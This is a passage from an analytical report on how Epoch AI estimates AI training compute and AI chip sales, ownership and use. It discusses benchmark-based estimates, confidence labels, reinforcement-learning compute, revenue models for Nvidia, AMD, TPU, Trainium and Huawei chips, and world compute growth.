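| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 times too high |
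| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 times too low |

Across all the tests, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The method assumes that a model uses compute as efficiently as the models used to fit the curves, so it overestimates the compute of more efficient models. Epoch AI reduced this problem by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It did not use the method for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, because that model came out later and probably benefited from better algorithms. It also excluded reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering and so score higher for a given amount of training.

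The test may overstate the method's accuracy, because it covers only models with known compute, and Epoch AI uses the method on closed models whose efficiency nobody outside the company knows. Cost figures allow a rough check for some of them. The benchmark estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about $50 million at $2 per H100-hour, 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilization. This is consistent with the statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the model cost "a few $10M's to train". The estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about $90 million on the same assumptions, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of its pretraining at around $200 million.

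Compute estimates inferred from benchmark scores should not be used to study how compute relates to benchmark scores. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain found that above 10²⁴ FLOP, accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rises by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and better methods raise its score 12 points above the trend. An annotator working backward from the score would estimate 10²⁶ FLOP, which would place the model exactly on the trend line. Researchers who used that estimate to study the trend would mistake the better methods for more compute and find a closer relationship than really exists.

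Epoch AI therefore tells users to exclude estimates based on benchmark scores, which they can do by filtering on the database's estimation method field. The field can list several methods for one model. For Gemini 1.0 Ultra, for example, Epoch AI combined benchmark scores with hardware details, so users need to drop every record that lists benchmarks, even if it also lists another method. Excluding these records makes the sample less representative, because benchmark-based estimates are meant for closed models, many of which come from the leading developers.

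### Confidence labels

An annotator also labels how uncertain a record is. The labels are 90 percent intervals, meaning that the true value should fall inside about nine times out of ten:

| Label | Margin either way | Range for a recorded value of 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 3.3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Likely | 10 times | 10²³ to 10²⁵ |
| Speculative | 31 times | 3.2 × 10²² to 3.1 × 10²⁵ |

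Even a Confident figure can therefore cover a ninefold range, and a Speculative one covers a nearly thousandfold range. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the definition as a 90 percent interval dates from June 2024. The dataset's main page describes Confident records as accurate within a factor of three, without mentioning the 90 percent.

The annotator chooses a label based on what they had to assume. If the developer reported everything needed for the calculation, the record is Confident. A missing utilization figure doesn't change that, because the usual range of 30 to 50 percent is narrow compared with a factor of three. More serious gaps make a record Likely. For example, the developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, trained it for a week on one V100 but did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's faster matrix circuits. Those missing details could change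 the result by a factor of four. If the annotator has only a plausible range for the hardware and the training time, the record is usually Speculative. Some developers say only that training took "months" or that the data had "trillions" of points. Epoch AI marks Speculative records with a question mark on its graphs.

A single confidence label covers the training compute, the number of parameters and the size of the dataset, and it reflects whichever is least certain. A model with a precise compute figure can therefore have a low-confidence label because its developer was vague about the size of the dataset. Confidence labels appear on 3,535 records, about two and a half times as many as have a compute figure, so most of the labels don't describe a compute estimate. DataHub's March 2026 copy of the data also has columns for lower and upper bounds on compute, which give a finer measure of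 uncertainty.

An estimate's label doesn't always match its stated uncertainty, as with GPT-4. OpenAI never published the model's training details, so Epoch AI estimated the hardware and duration from secondhand reports and arrived at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The documentation uses GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative estimate, with a margin of a factor of 31. But the note in Epoch AI's data gives a 90 percent interval of 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within a factor of 2.6 of the estimate and would be narrow enough for the Confident label. A separate list of large models describes the estimate as "low-precision". Even the narrow interval includes 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold in European law.

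The interval can be that narrow even with three uncertain inputs, because their errors partly cancel. If the number of chips, the training time and the utilization are each known within a factor of 1.5, and their errors are independent, their product is known within a factor of about 2. If all three err in the same direction, the product can be off by a factor of about 3.4. Independence is an optimistic assumption for GPT-4, since the inputs may all come from the same few reports. Epoch AI may use the wider label to allow for the chance that those reports are wrong.

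Nobody appears to have checked whether Epoch AI's confidence labels are right nine times out of ten. Epoch AI checked its automated method for recording number formats and found it was wrong for 4 percent of 192 models, but its documentation gives no comparable result for the labels.

### How many developers name their chips

Hugging Face, which runs the most widely used site for sharing AI models, has measured how often developers disclose their training hardware. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) examined the site's roughly 4,000 most downloaded models as of early May 2026. They searched each model's card (the description developers post with it) and any linked paper or code repository.

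A program searched text for signs of chips from 14 suppliers, seven of them Chinese. Strong evidence, such as a mention of CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, could be enough to classify a model immediately. If the evidence was weaker, the program passed the text to a language model to decide. The researchers published the code, the prompts and the resulting dataset, along with a tool for tracing how the program classified any model.

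They found signs of Nvidia chips for 1,581 of 3,876 models (41 percent) and no sign of any chip for more than 40 percent. The second group includes some models whose developers did disclose their hardware, because the program did not track a few suppliers, such as Cerebras, and because some information appears only in Chinese-language announcements.

The count of Nvidia models may be too high because a model card can mention CUDA only in its instructions for running the model, which is weak evidence of how the developer trained it. Some other signals, such as Apple's MLX software, are also common in such instructions. Ríos and colleagues do not report an error rate for the program, although anyone could estimate one from the published data.

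Even a correct match supplies only one part of the compute estimate. The annotator also needs the number of chips and the training time, which fewer developers disclose. Closed models are no better documented. Ríos and colleagues note that Epoch AI has training hardware for 38 percent of the closed models on its notable list, and some of those entries come from outside reports.

### Reinforcement learning and a corrected estimate

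The training compute total in Epoch AI's database is the sum of the compute used in pretraining, when a language model learns to predict text, and in post-training, which includes later steps such as fine-tuning on selected examples. According to Epoch AI, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when European lawmakers drafted the AI Act. An estimate based on multiplying a model's parameters by the tokens in its training data therefore covered nearly all of the compute.

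Developers train reasoning models heavily through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes the answers that earn a reward more likely. The standard formula for estimating training compute misses these answers because the model writes them itself, so they are not part of the original training data. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four to five times a year. It also warned that reasoning training could soon take up most of total training compute.

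DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was an early test of how well outsiders could estimate this part. DeepSeek built it by adding reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI estimated that the main phase had 8,000 steps, each with 1,024 questions and 64 answers per question, at an average of 4,000 tokens per answer. It counted 8 FLOP per active parameter for each token: 4 to generate it, because this model's attention mechanism is expensive on long texts, and 4 for the backward pass:

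8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 8 ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

That is about a fifth of the pretraining compute. Epoch AI estimated that turning V3 into R1 cost around $1 million. The numbers of questions and answers came from an earlier DeepSeek project, and Epoch AI called them the biggest source of uncertainty.

DeepSeek later disclosed the chip-hours. *DeepSeek R1*, an online summary of the model's technical details, gives 101,000 H800-hours for the main phase and 147,000 for all of the additional training, which would cost $294,000 at $2 an hour. The additional training took about 6 percent as many chip-hours as V3's pretraining. At the same 23 percent utilization as that pretraining, the main phase would come to about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a fifth of the estimate. The estimate was too high, because even at full utilization, chips at the speed Epoch AI had assumed could have done only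 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP in 101,000 hours.

The disclosure was also easy to misread. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared the $294,000 figure with the spending of big technology companies, but that figure excludes the roughly $5.3 million cost of pretraining V3.

Reinforcement learning also makes the hardware method less reliable. Generating answers uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does, so the usual 30 to 50 percent utilization would give too high a total. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses 15 to 35 percent for pretraining on H800s. For reinforcement learning, it gives 5 to 20 percent in the main text but 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. Reasoning training also has no agreed definition. As The Decoder reported in 2025, some developers also use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates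 worked examples, and compute estimates don't always specify which steps they cover.

A pretraining compute figure can miss improvements that come from post-training. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 series all started from the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months the improvement came from post-training. The formula based on parameters and pretraining tokens would give the same figure for all of them. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though it was better at many tasks. Epoch roughly estimates that the new post-training methods let developers cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance.

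### Synthetic data, teachers and experiments

Some of the compute used to create a model falls outside its training run. Developers increasingly use one model to write training text for another. Generating this synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25 percent as much compute as pretraining, according to Epoch AI, which considers phi-4 an extreme case. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3 percent of the training compute. A database entry that covers only the small model's training run would make that model look remarkably efficient.

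It's not obvious how to account for a teacher model's training compute. If annotators added all of it to the figure for every model that learned from the teacher, they would count the same operations many times. Meta, for example, distilled more than one Llama 4 model from its largest one, Behemoth. Epoch AI leaves compute spent on synthetic data out of the total, but the copy of its frontier models file on DataHub has a separate column for compute spent on distillation or synthetic data. Where that column has an entry, users can decide what to add.

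Experiments are a much larger omission. Before a final training run, developers test ideas at smaller scales and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with total spending on compute for research and development (R&D):

| Company | Period of R&D spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
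| MiniMax | Late 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. To estimate the cost of their final training runs, Denain and Wu mostly took compute figures from Epoch AI's database and converted them to dollars, using a range of utilization rates and chip prices. Any errors in the database therefore affect their estimates of the share of spending that went to final runs. About 40 percent of MiniMax's total for final runs comes from a single video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent.

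The other two figures also have weaknesses. OpenAI's spending comes from press reports, and the $5 billion depends on an assumption about how the company spreads the cost of its chips over time. Z.ai's total covers rented computing but not hardware the company owns, so the true share for final runs may be lower. The figures are also shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of operations because experiments tend to leave chips idle for longer. Still, the estimates for all three companies would have to be very wrong for final runs to make up most of their R&D compute.

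The training compute figure can therefore fall from one model to the next while the developer's total compute use grows. OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, the year it released GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference, which includes serving customers. If final training runs still took about a tenth of the R&D half, they would account for about 5 percent of the company's compute.

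### The largest known training run

The estimate for Grok 4, the current record at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, depends on several assumptions. Epoch AI started from what was known about Grok 3's training, assumed how much xAI had scaled it up, and estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. Epoch AI describes the company statements behind these figures as "often vague".

The compute and chip-hour estimates are also hard to reconcile if training used 16-bit arithmetic, because they would imply 57 percent utilization, which is above the usual range. At 8 bits they imply about 29 percent, so xAI may have done much of the training in that format, or one of the estimates may be off. An earlier list from Epoch AI gives Grok 3 a total of 4.6 × 10²⁶. The two models' estimates are so close that either model could have used more compute.

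Grok 4 came out in 2025, and other developers have probably trained models with more compute since, but they haven't published enough to show it. Its successor, Grok 5, may not settle which model used the most. 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that Grok 5 was still unreleased in early December 2026. In April, xAI's founder, Elon Musk, said that the company's Colossus II data center was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion.

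Those numbers are not enough for an estimate. If the 6-trillion-parameter model trained on 50 trillion tokens, pretraining would take 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP if the model were dense, but only 1.8 × 10²⁶ if a tenth of its parameters were active. The first figure would break Grok 4's record, and the second would fall well short of it. The hardware method doesn't help much here, because Colossus II also supplies computing power to Anthropic under an agreement that covers about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs. Counting every chip on the site would credit Grok with some of Anthropic's compute.

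## AI chips: a catalog of accelerators and estimates of who bought them

Epoch AI's catalog of chip specifications includes peak speed, which annotators need to convert chip-hours into training compute. Four related datasets estimate how many AI chips each designer has sold, which companies own them, which developers use them and how much of the world's chip-making capacity they take up.

### What the catalog includes

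The catalog covers more than 180 accelerators, up from over 100 when Epoch AI launched it. Annotators start from the list of notable models and add the chips that trained them. Few developers disclose which chips they used, so this method alone would miss important hardware. Epoch AI also adds chips that are clearly made for machine learning, based on the manufacturer's description, the number formats they support or the chip family they belong to.

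The second route is worded differently on the dataset's main page, where a chip qualifies if a major cloud provider rents it out for machine learning. The difference matters for chips that a company builds only for its own use. Meta has no cloud division, but its MTIA chips are in the catalog, so annotators seem to follow the broader rule. The catalog excludes ordinary central processors (CPUs), although the chip-type field still has a value for them.

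Each version of a chip has its own row. The H100, for example, comes as a module for specialized servers and as a slower card that fits a standard slot. If a developer says only that it used H100s, the annotator has to decide which version is more likely. Most specifications come from manufacturers' datasheets, and many columns are empty.

### Several speeds and prices for one chip

A single row contains several speeds. These are the values that Epoch AI gives for the A100:

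| Type of arithmetic | Peak operations per second |
|---|---|
| 64-bit, ordinary | 9.7 × 10¹² |
| 32-bit, ordinary | 1.9 × 10¹³ |
| 16-bit, ordinary | 7.8 × 10¹³ |
| TF32 (a reduced form of 32-bit), tensor | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| 16-bit, tensor | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| 8-bit whole numbers | 6.2 × 10¹⁴ |

The tensor speeds come from tensor cores, circuits that multiply the large grids of numbers used in AI training. Chip makers began adding them in 2017. The column labeled "FP16 (half precision) performance" lists the speed without tensor cores, which is a quarter of the tensor speed. Using it to estimate the compute of a typical 16-bit training run would give a result four times too low.

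All these speeds are theoretical peaks, and the catalog has no column for the speeds chips achieve in practice. They are also for dense calculations, and are half the speeds Nvidia advertises with sparsity.

The choice of column also affects measured progress. At the catalog's launch, Epoch AI found that raw operations per second had grown by about 20 percent a year, with further gains from tensor cores and shorter number formats. A trend line for ordinary 32-bit speed would leave out those gains.

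Prices also need care because sources differ. The catalog gives the A100's release price as $15,000, without bulk discounts, while the sales dataset uses $12,000. According to You and colleagues, press reports put a standalone A100 at about $10,000 in 2023, while Nvidia's eight-chip server launched at $199,000, or about $25,000 per chip. Epoch AI also reports that leading chips become 30 percent more cost-effective each year. Constant discounts would not change that trend, but if buyers now get larger discounts than they did a few years ago, the real improvement has been faster than reported.

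### Total processing performance

The catalog also has a field for total processing performance (TPP), which makes it easier to compare chips that use different number formats. Epoch AI multiplies the speed in each format by the number of bits and keeps the highest result. For the A100 at 8 bits, this is:

6.24 × 10¹⁴ × 8 ≈ 4.99 × 10¹⁵

The 16-bit tensor speed gives the same answer, because it is half as high and each number is twice as long. The ordinary 16-bit speed would give only about 1.25 × 10¹⁵.

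US export controls also use TPP. The Commerce Department's October 2023 rule restricted sales to China of chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, counted in trillions. The A100, at 4,992, was just over the limit. The rule set lower limits for chips with a high performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. TPP under the rule is based on dense speeds; with sparsity, the A100 would have scored near 10,000.

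A chip's TPP alone does not determine whether a company may export it today. Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip for the Chinese market, has a TPP of about 2,400, but the US government blocked its sale there in April 2025. Later that year, Nvidia received permission to sell China the H200, which has a TPP of nearly 16,000 because its arithmetic speed is about the same as the H100's.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* uses TPP instead of 8-bit speed to convert chips to H100-equivalents. Both methods give about 0.315 for the A100, but TPP avoids the undercount in Epoch AI's conversion for chips with no fast 8-bit mode.

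### Counting chips from revenue

Chip designers rarely say how many chips they sell, so You and colleagues start from revenue:

chips sold = revenue × product's share of revenue ÷ average price

These inputs are all uncertain, except for revenue in some cases, so Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo sampling. A program picks a random value from each input's plausible range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. Epoch AI publishes the median result and a 90 percent interval, which runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

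AMD's third quarter of 2024 shows how the calculation works. AMD reported data center revenue of $3.55 billion, which combines its Instinct AI chips with ordinary server processors. You et al. estimate that Instinct made up about 42 percent of this, or $1.5 billion. AMD did not disclose that figure, so You et al. interpolated it from AMD's statements that MI300 revenue passed $1 billion in the second quarter and that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion for the year.

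AMD's main AI chip at the time was the MI300X. The published chip counts imply that it brought in about 78 percent of Instinct revenue that quarter, and the midpoint of its estimated price range is $12,500:

3.55 × 10⁹ × 0.42 × 0.78 ÷ 12,500 ≈ 93,000 chips

Epoch AI published a median of 94,469 chips in January 2026, with an interval from 75,488 to 118,566. The 78 percent comes from the same records, so the match isn't an independent check on the estimate. Much of the uncertainty comes from the price. Microsoft reportedly paid about $10,000 per chip, and at that price the same revenue would mean about 116,000 chips, compared with about 78,000 at $15,000.

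The product shares are also uncertain. AMD sold a related chip, the MI300A, mainly for scientific computing. You and colleagues write that most of the 44,500 MI300As for the American supercomputer El Capitan arrived in the second and third quarters of 2024 and that sales then declined. But in the January 2026 records, sales peaked in the fourth quarter at 52,315 and totaled about 110,000 for the year. Either other customers bought more MI300As than El Capitan uses, or the records overstate revenue from this chip.

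### Checking the method against Nvidia

Nvidia reports its computing revenue separately from networking, and it often says roughly how much came from each generation of chips. In the year to January 2025, computing revenue was $102.3 billion, nearly all of it from hardware. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also given unit sales. By October 2025, Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million newer Blackwell chips outside China. Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwells, counting the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately.

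Epoch AI's estimates for the same period were 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The Hopper estimate is close to the number Nvidia disclosed, but the match does not independently confirm it. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a bug that had made its code use higher prices than intended. Fixing the bug raised the estimate above Nvidia's number, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which brought the estimate back to almost where it had been.

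The Blackwell comparison is a better test. The estimate was off by about 15 percent, which is respectable for an outside estimate, but the intervals were too narrow. The 95th percentiles for all quarters add up to 2.97 million chips, a sum the true total should almost never exceed. Nvidia's figure is higher, though Huang may have rounded up. You and colleagues think a chief executive would be more likely to round down. They suggest that they may have assumed slightly too high a price for Blackwell chips or assigned too much revenue to Hopper.

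### Google's and Amazon's own chips

For Google's TPUs, the estimates of both revenue and price are indirect. Google buys the chips from Broadcom, which reported about $20 billion in AI semiconductor revenue for its 2025 fiscal year. Broadcom's executives said roughly 65 percent of such revenue, or about $13 billion, came from custom AI chips. You et al. attribute about $12 billion of that to Google, based partly on analysts' estimates and partly on the growth of Google's capital spending.

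Converting this spending into a number of chips requires a second model, which estimates the price per chip. You and colleagues estimate what each TPU costs to make, including its silicon, memory and packaging, and then add Broadcom's profit. At a 50 percent margin, a chip that costs $5,000 to make sells for $10,000, and at 65 percent it sells for about $14,300. They estimate a price of $12,000 for the TPUv7. The Information, a technology news site, reported the same figure, but a research firm they do not name put the price at $8,000. At $8,000, the same spending would buy 50 percent more chips than at $12,000.

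The mix of TPU versions can affect estimates of total computing power more than the number of chips does. In January 2026, Epoch AI cited feedback from experts when it changed its assumptions about Broadcom's margins and about when each version entered production. The estimated number of TPUs rose by only 5 percent, but their estimated computing power rose by 36 percent because the revised estimates included a larger share of newer versions.

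Broadcom's revenue has since become harder to interpret because analysts now have to split it among more customers and products. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that the company started shipping a chip for OpenAI in 2026. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* adds that shipments of TPUs for Anthropic and custom chips for Meta were also growing. For the third quarter of 2026, Epoch AI estimates TPU shipments of roughly 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100e. That is not far below the 2.4 million H100e in its January records for Nvidia in the third quarter of 2025.

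The largest known error in the dataset was in the estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 shipments. In the January 2026 records, Epoch AI said it was "relatively confident" that shipments exceeded 2 million in 2024 and 2025. Amazon then disclosed its volumes, and in March Epoch AI cut its estimate from about 2.5 million to about 1.4 million. This removed about 0.7 million H100e, or roughly 5 percent of the world total at the time. The original range of 2 to 3 million was too high partly because Epoch AI had probably overestimated the number of chips at the two campuses it started from. In September 2026, it estimated that the Indiana campus had about 700,000 chips at the end of 2025, rather than the million it had expected.

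### Huawei and the Commerce Department

Huawei publishes too little for a revenue model, so You and colleagues combine other people's estimates. For 2024, most sources put sales of the Ascend 910B, then Huawei's main AI chip, at 400,000 to 450,000, although the *Financial Times* reported only 200,000. There is less agreement about 2025, when production shifted to the more powerful 910C:

| Source | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | Total for 2025 |
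|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Bernstein, an investment research firm | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| Bloomberg | Not given | About 300,000 | Not given |
| US Commerce Department | Not given | Not given | 200,000 |
| You and colleagues | About 200,000 | About 600,000 | About 800,000 |

The highest total is four times the lowest. You and colleagues plausibly suggest that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. Huawei had relied on processor silicon from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and on imported memory until the United States tightened its controls. If so, the higher figures also include chips that Huawei could sell only while its imported parts lasted. You and colleagues mostly follow SemiAnalysis because its work is more detailed and it specializes in semiconductors.

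Their estimate for 2025 is 530,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval from 450,000 to 620,000. At the same speed per chip, Bernstein's numbers come to about 390,000 H100e and the Commerce Department's to at most about 150,000. Both fall below the interval, which is much narrower than the spread among the three estimates. The January records include a warning that the ranges for Huawei's unit sales are "relatively unprincipled" and should not be taken too literally.

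In the January records, each of Huawei's quarterly sales figures is a fourth of the annual estimate. Sales of the 910C therefore appear to jump from 12,500 in the last quarter of 2024 to 150,000 in the first quarter of 2025, although the real increase was probably more gradual.

Later versions of the dataset include Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer. Epoch AI bases its Cambricon estimates on the company's annual report, which gives the number of units it made and sold.

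### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides estimated chip sales among companies. This is simple for custom chips sold to a single buyer. It assigns all TPUs up to the end of 2025 to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. It assigns Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group.

Nvidia's customers are harder to separate, so Epoch AI starts from analysts' estimates. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, attributed 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft. About 88 percent of Nvidia's revenue came from data centers, so Microsoft's share of data center revenue was a little over 21 percent. Epoch AI divides up the chips using such shares, adjusted slightly because the largest customers pay less per chip.

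The shares also have to agree with what Nvidia says about its customers. For most of 2025, Nvidia said that "large cloud service providers" made up about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI takes this to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, but not Meta, which doesn't rent out computing. The analysts estimated that Microsoft, Amazon and Google together made up only 37 percent in 2024. To close the gap, Epoch AI raised the shares of Amazon and Google by about two percentage points each and attributed part of the rest to Oracle, whose capital spending had grown quickly.

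Evidence about how many chips a company bought can vary widely, as it does for Meta. The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta bought 224,000 Hopper chips in 2024. Early that year, Meta said it planned to buy 340,000, about 50 percent more, but it never confirmed whether it did. For 2025, Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data center revenue from 11 to about 13 percent, because at 11 percent, Nvidia chips would have become a smaller part of Meta's fast-growing capital spending.

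This dataset defines ownership loosely. For instance, some of the chips that Epoch AI assigns to xAI belong partly to outside investors. The Chinese total leaves out smuggled chips, so it is probably too low. The dataset also does not show where chips are, and American companies often build data centers abroad. Epoch AI's newer dataset on chip imports uses customs records to estimate location. By its estimates, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China makes itself.

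### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so they barely appear in the ownership data. Google owns far more chips than its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, can use, because Google also needs them for search and advertising and rents many to other companies.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) therefore makes a separate estimate for five American developers. These are the figures for December 2025, according to Epoch AI:

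| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

The estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's disclosure that it used about 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI adjusts this to 1.95 gigawatts to account for rounding and other possible errors, and assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. Including its share of the server and other computing equipment, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts, while a Blackwell chip needs about 2,090 watts but does 2.5 times as much work. Depending on the mix, the estimate could therefore range from about 1.3 million H100e for an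 all-Hopper fleet to about 2.4 million for an all-Blackwell fleet.

Epoch AI checked its main estimate against one based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending and chip rental prices. This second estimate was 1.64 million H100e, close to the main result. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gave 506,000 H100e and the power method gave 384,000.

The figure for Anthropic comes mainly from a less reliable source, a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI may be biased and widens the interval accordingly. According to the memo, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, but it reportedly spent only 42 percent as much on cloud computing in 2025. If its computing power were also 42 percent of OpenAI's, it would have about 730,000 H100e, which is below the interval.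 Both percentages could still be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips.

It's also unclear what counts as a developer's own use. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and Epoch AI estimates that this could take up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's whole fleet. Epoch AI excludes this compute from OpenAI's total but includes similar arrangements in Anthropic's, because Anthropic pays for the computing.

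A ranking can be reliable even when the intervals overlap. For example, if two companies both own Nvidia chips and the main uncertainty is how many chips Nvidia sold, a lower total than estimated would mean fewer chips for both companies, but the larger owner would still be larger. Some records in the ownership and sales data have no interval because Epoch AI has no probability model for them, and these may be among the least certain.

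### Wafers, packaging and memory

In its components dataset, Epoch AI estimates how much of the world's advanced chip-making capacity went into AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in 2024 and 2025. The estimates cover three inputs: silicon wafers made with the most advanced processes, the packaging that joins a processor to its memory, and high-bandwidth memory.

On the supply side, Epoch AI estimates wafers and memory from suppliers' revenue. TSMC earned $8.01 billion from its 3-nanometer wafers in the last quarter of 2025. At an estimated $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers, close to SemiAnalysis's estimate of 385,000. If TSMC has 90 percent of the market, the world total is about 445,000. TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI interpolates it from year-end figures in industry reports.

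To estimate demand for materials, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips in its sales dataset by the materials each chip needs. It dates this demand 8 to 10 weeks before the chips are sold, because manufacturers use the materials during production. An error in the sales data carries over into the components data, so neither dataset can be used to confirm the other. However, the components data include Nvidia's unsold stock, which the sales data leave out. Reuters reported that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025.

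### The world total and its growth

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimated the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100 equivalents, up from more than 15 million in January. It also estimated that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI lowered its Trainium estimate between January and May, so a growth rate calculated from the two world totals would be unreliable.

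Epoch AI calculates growth from quarterly sales instead. In October 2026, it reported that the computing power of newly sold chips had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when the H100 arrived and demand surged after the release of ChatGPT, the rate was about sixfold. There are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may also reflect a gap between chip generations, as Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter ending in July.

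An earlier analysis estimated growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90 percent interval from 2.7 to 4.1. Its summary describes this as growth in total available capacity, but the trend line was fitted to quarterly sales. Capacity and sales can grow at different rates. If the world bought its first million chips one year and another million the next, annual sales would not have grown, but the total number of chips would have doubled.

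The earlier rate is probably also a little too high, because records for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only in 2024. Epoch AI considered the effect of the missing years minimal because these companies accounted for less than 10 percent of production. That share is correct for all the compute sold from 2022 to early 2024, but in the January records the three companies supplied about 25 percent of the compute sold in the first quarter of 2024. Part of the growth in the fitted line therefore reflects only the start of their records. The newer estimate avoids this problem by starting in 2024.

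Neither rate accounts for retired chips. This makes little difference while sales grow so quickly, because most of the world's AI compute is less than two years old. Delays between sale and use matter more, and can last weeks or months.

### Figures that readers cannot check

Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates at almost every step, from the price of a Blackwell server to Microsoft's share of Nvidia's sales. It can use only what the analysts' firms make public, and it warns that its work is no substitute for their paid research. The firms often know things well before the public does. SemiAnalysis writes that in early September 2025 it revealed Anthropic's demand for at least a million TPUs, which Anthropic and Google confirmed in October. But a company describing its own record has little reason to list its misses, and outsiders can't see all its forecasts.

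Sources that agree may also share an origin. One of the H100 prices that You and colleagues cite, $20,000 to $23,000, appeared in the *Financial Times*, but the newspaper was quoting SemiAnalysis, which is also the source of several other prices on the researchers' list. Counting these as separate evidence would make the price seem better established than it is.

Choosing among analysts' estimates is another source of error. In early 2025, Morgan Stanley estimated from packaging orders that Amazon would produce 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that year. You et al. thought this was too low and settled on about 2 million. Amazon's disclosure of about 1.4 million chips in total suggests that Morgan Stanley's estimate was closer.

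Epoch AI publishes the code for its models, so readers can replace a price or a customer's share and see how the result changes.

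## Comparing countries: the TOP500 list and surveys of cloud regions

Two sources outside Epoch AI let governments compare their computing capacity with that of other countries. TOP500 ranks supercomputers by a speed test, and surveys by researchers at Oxford and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) show which AI chips cloud companies rent out in each country. Neither source measures a country's total AI compute.

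### How TOP500 ranks supercomputers

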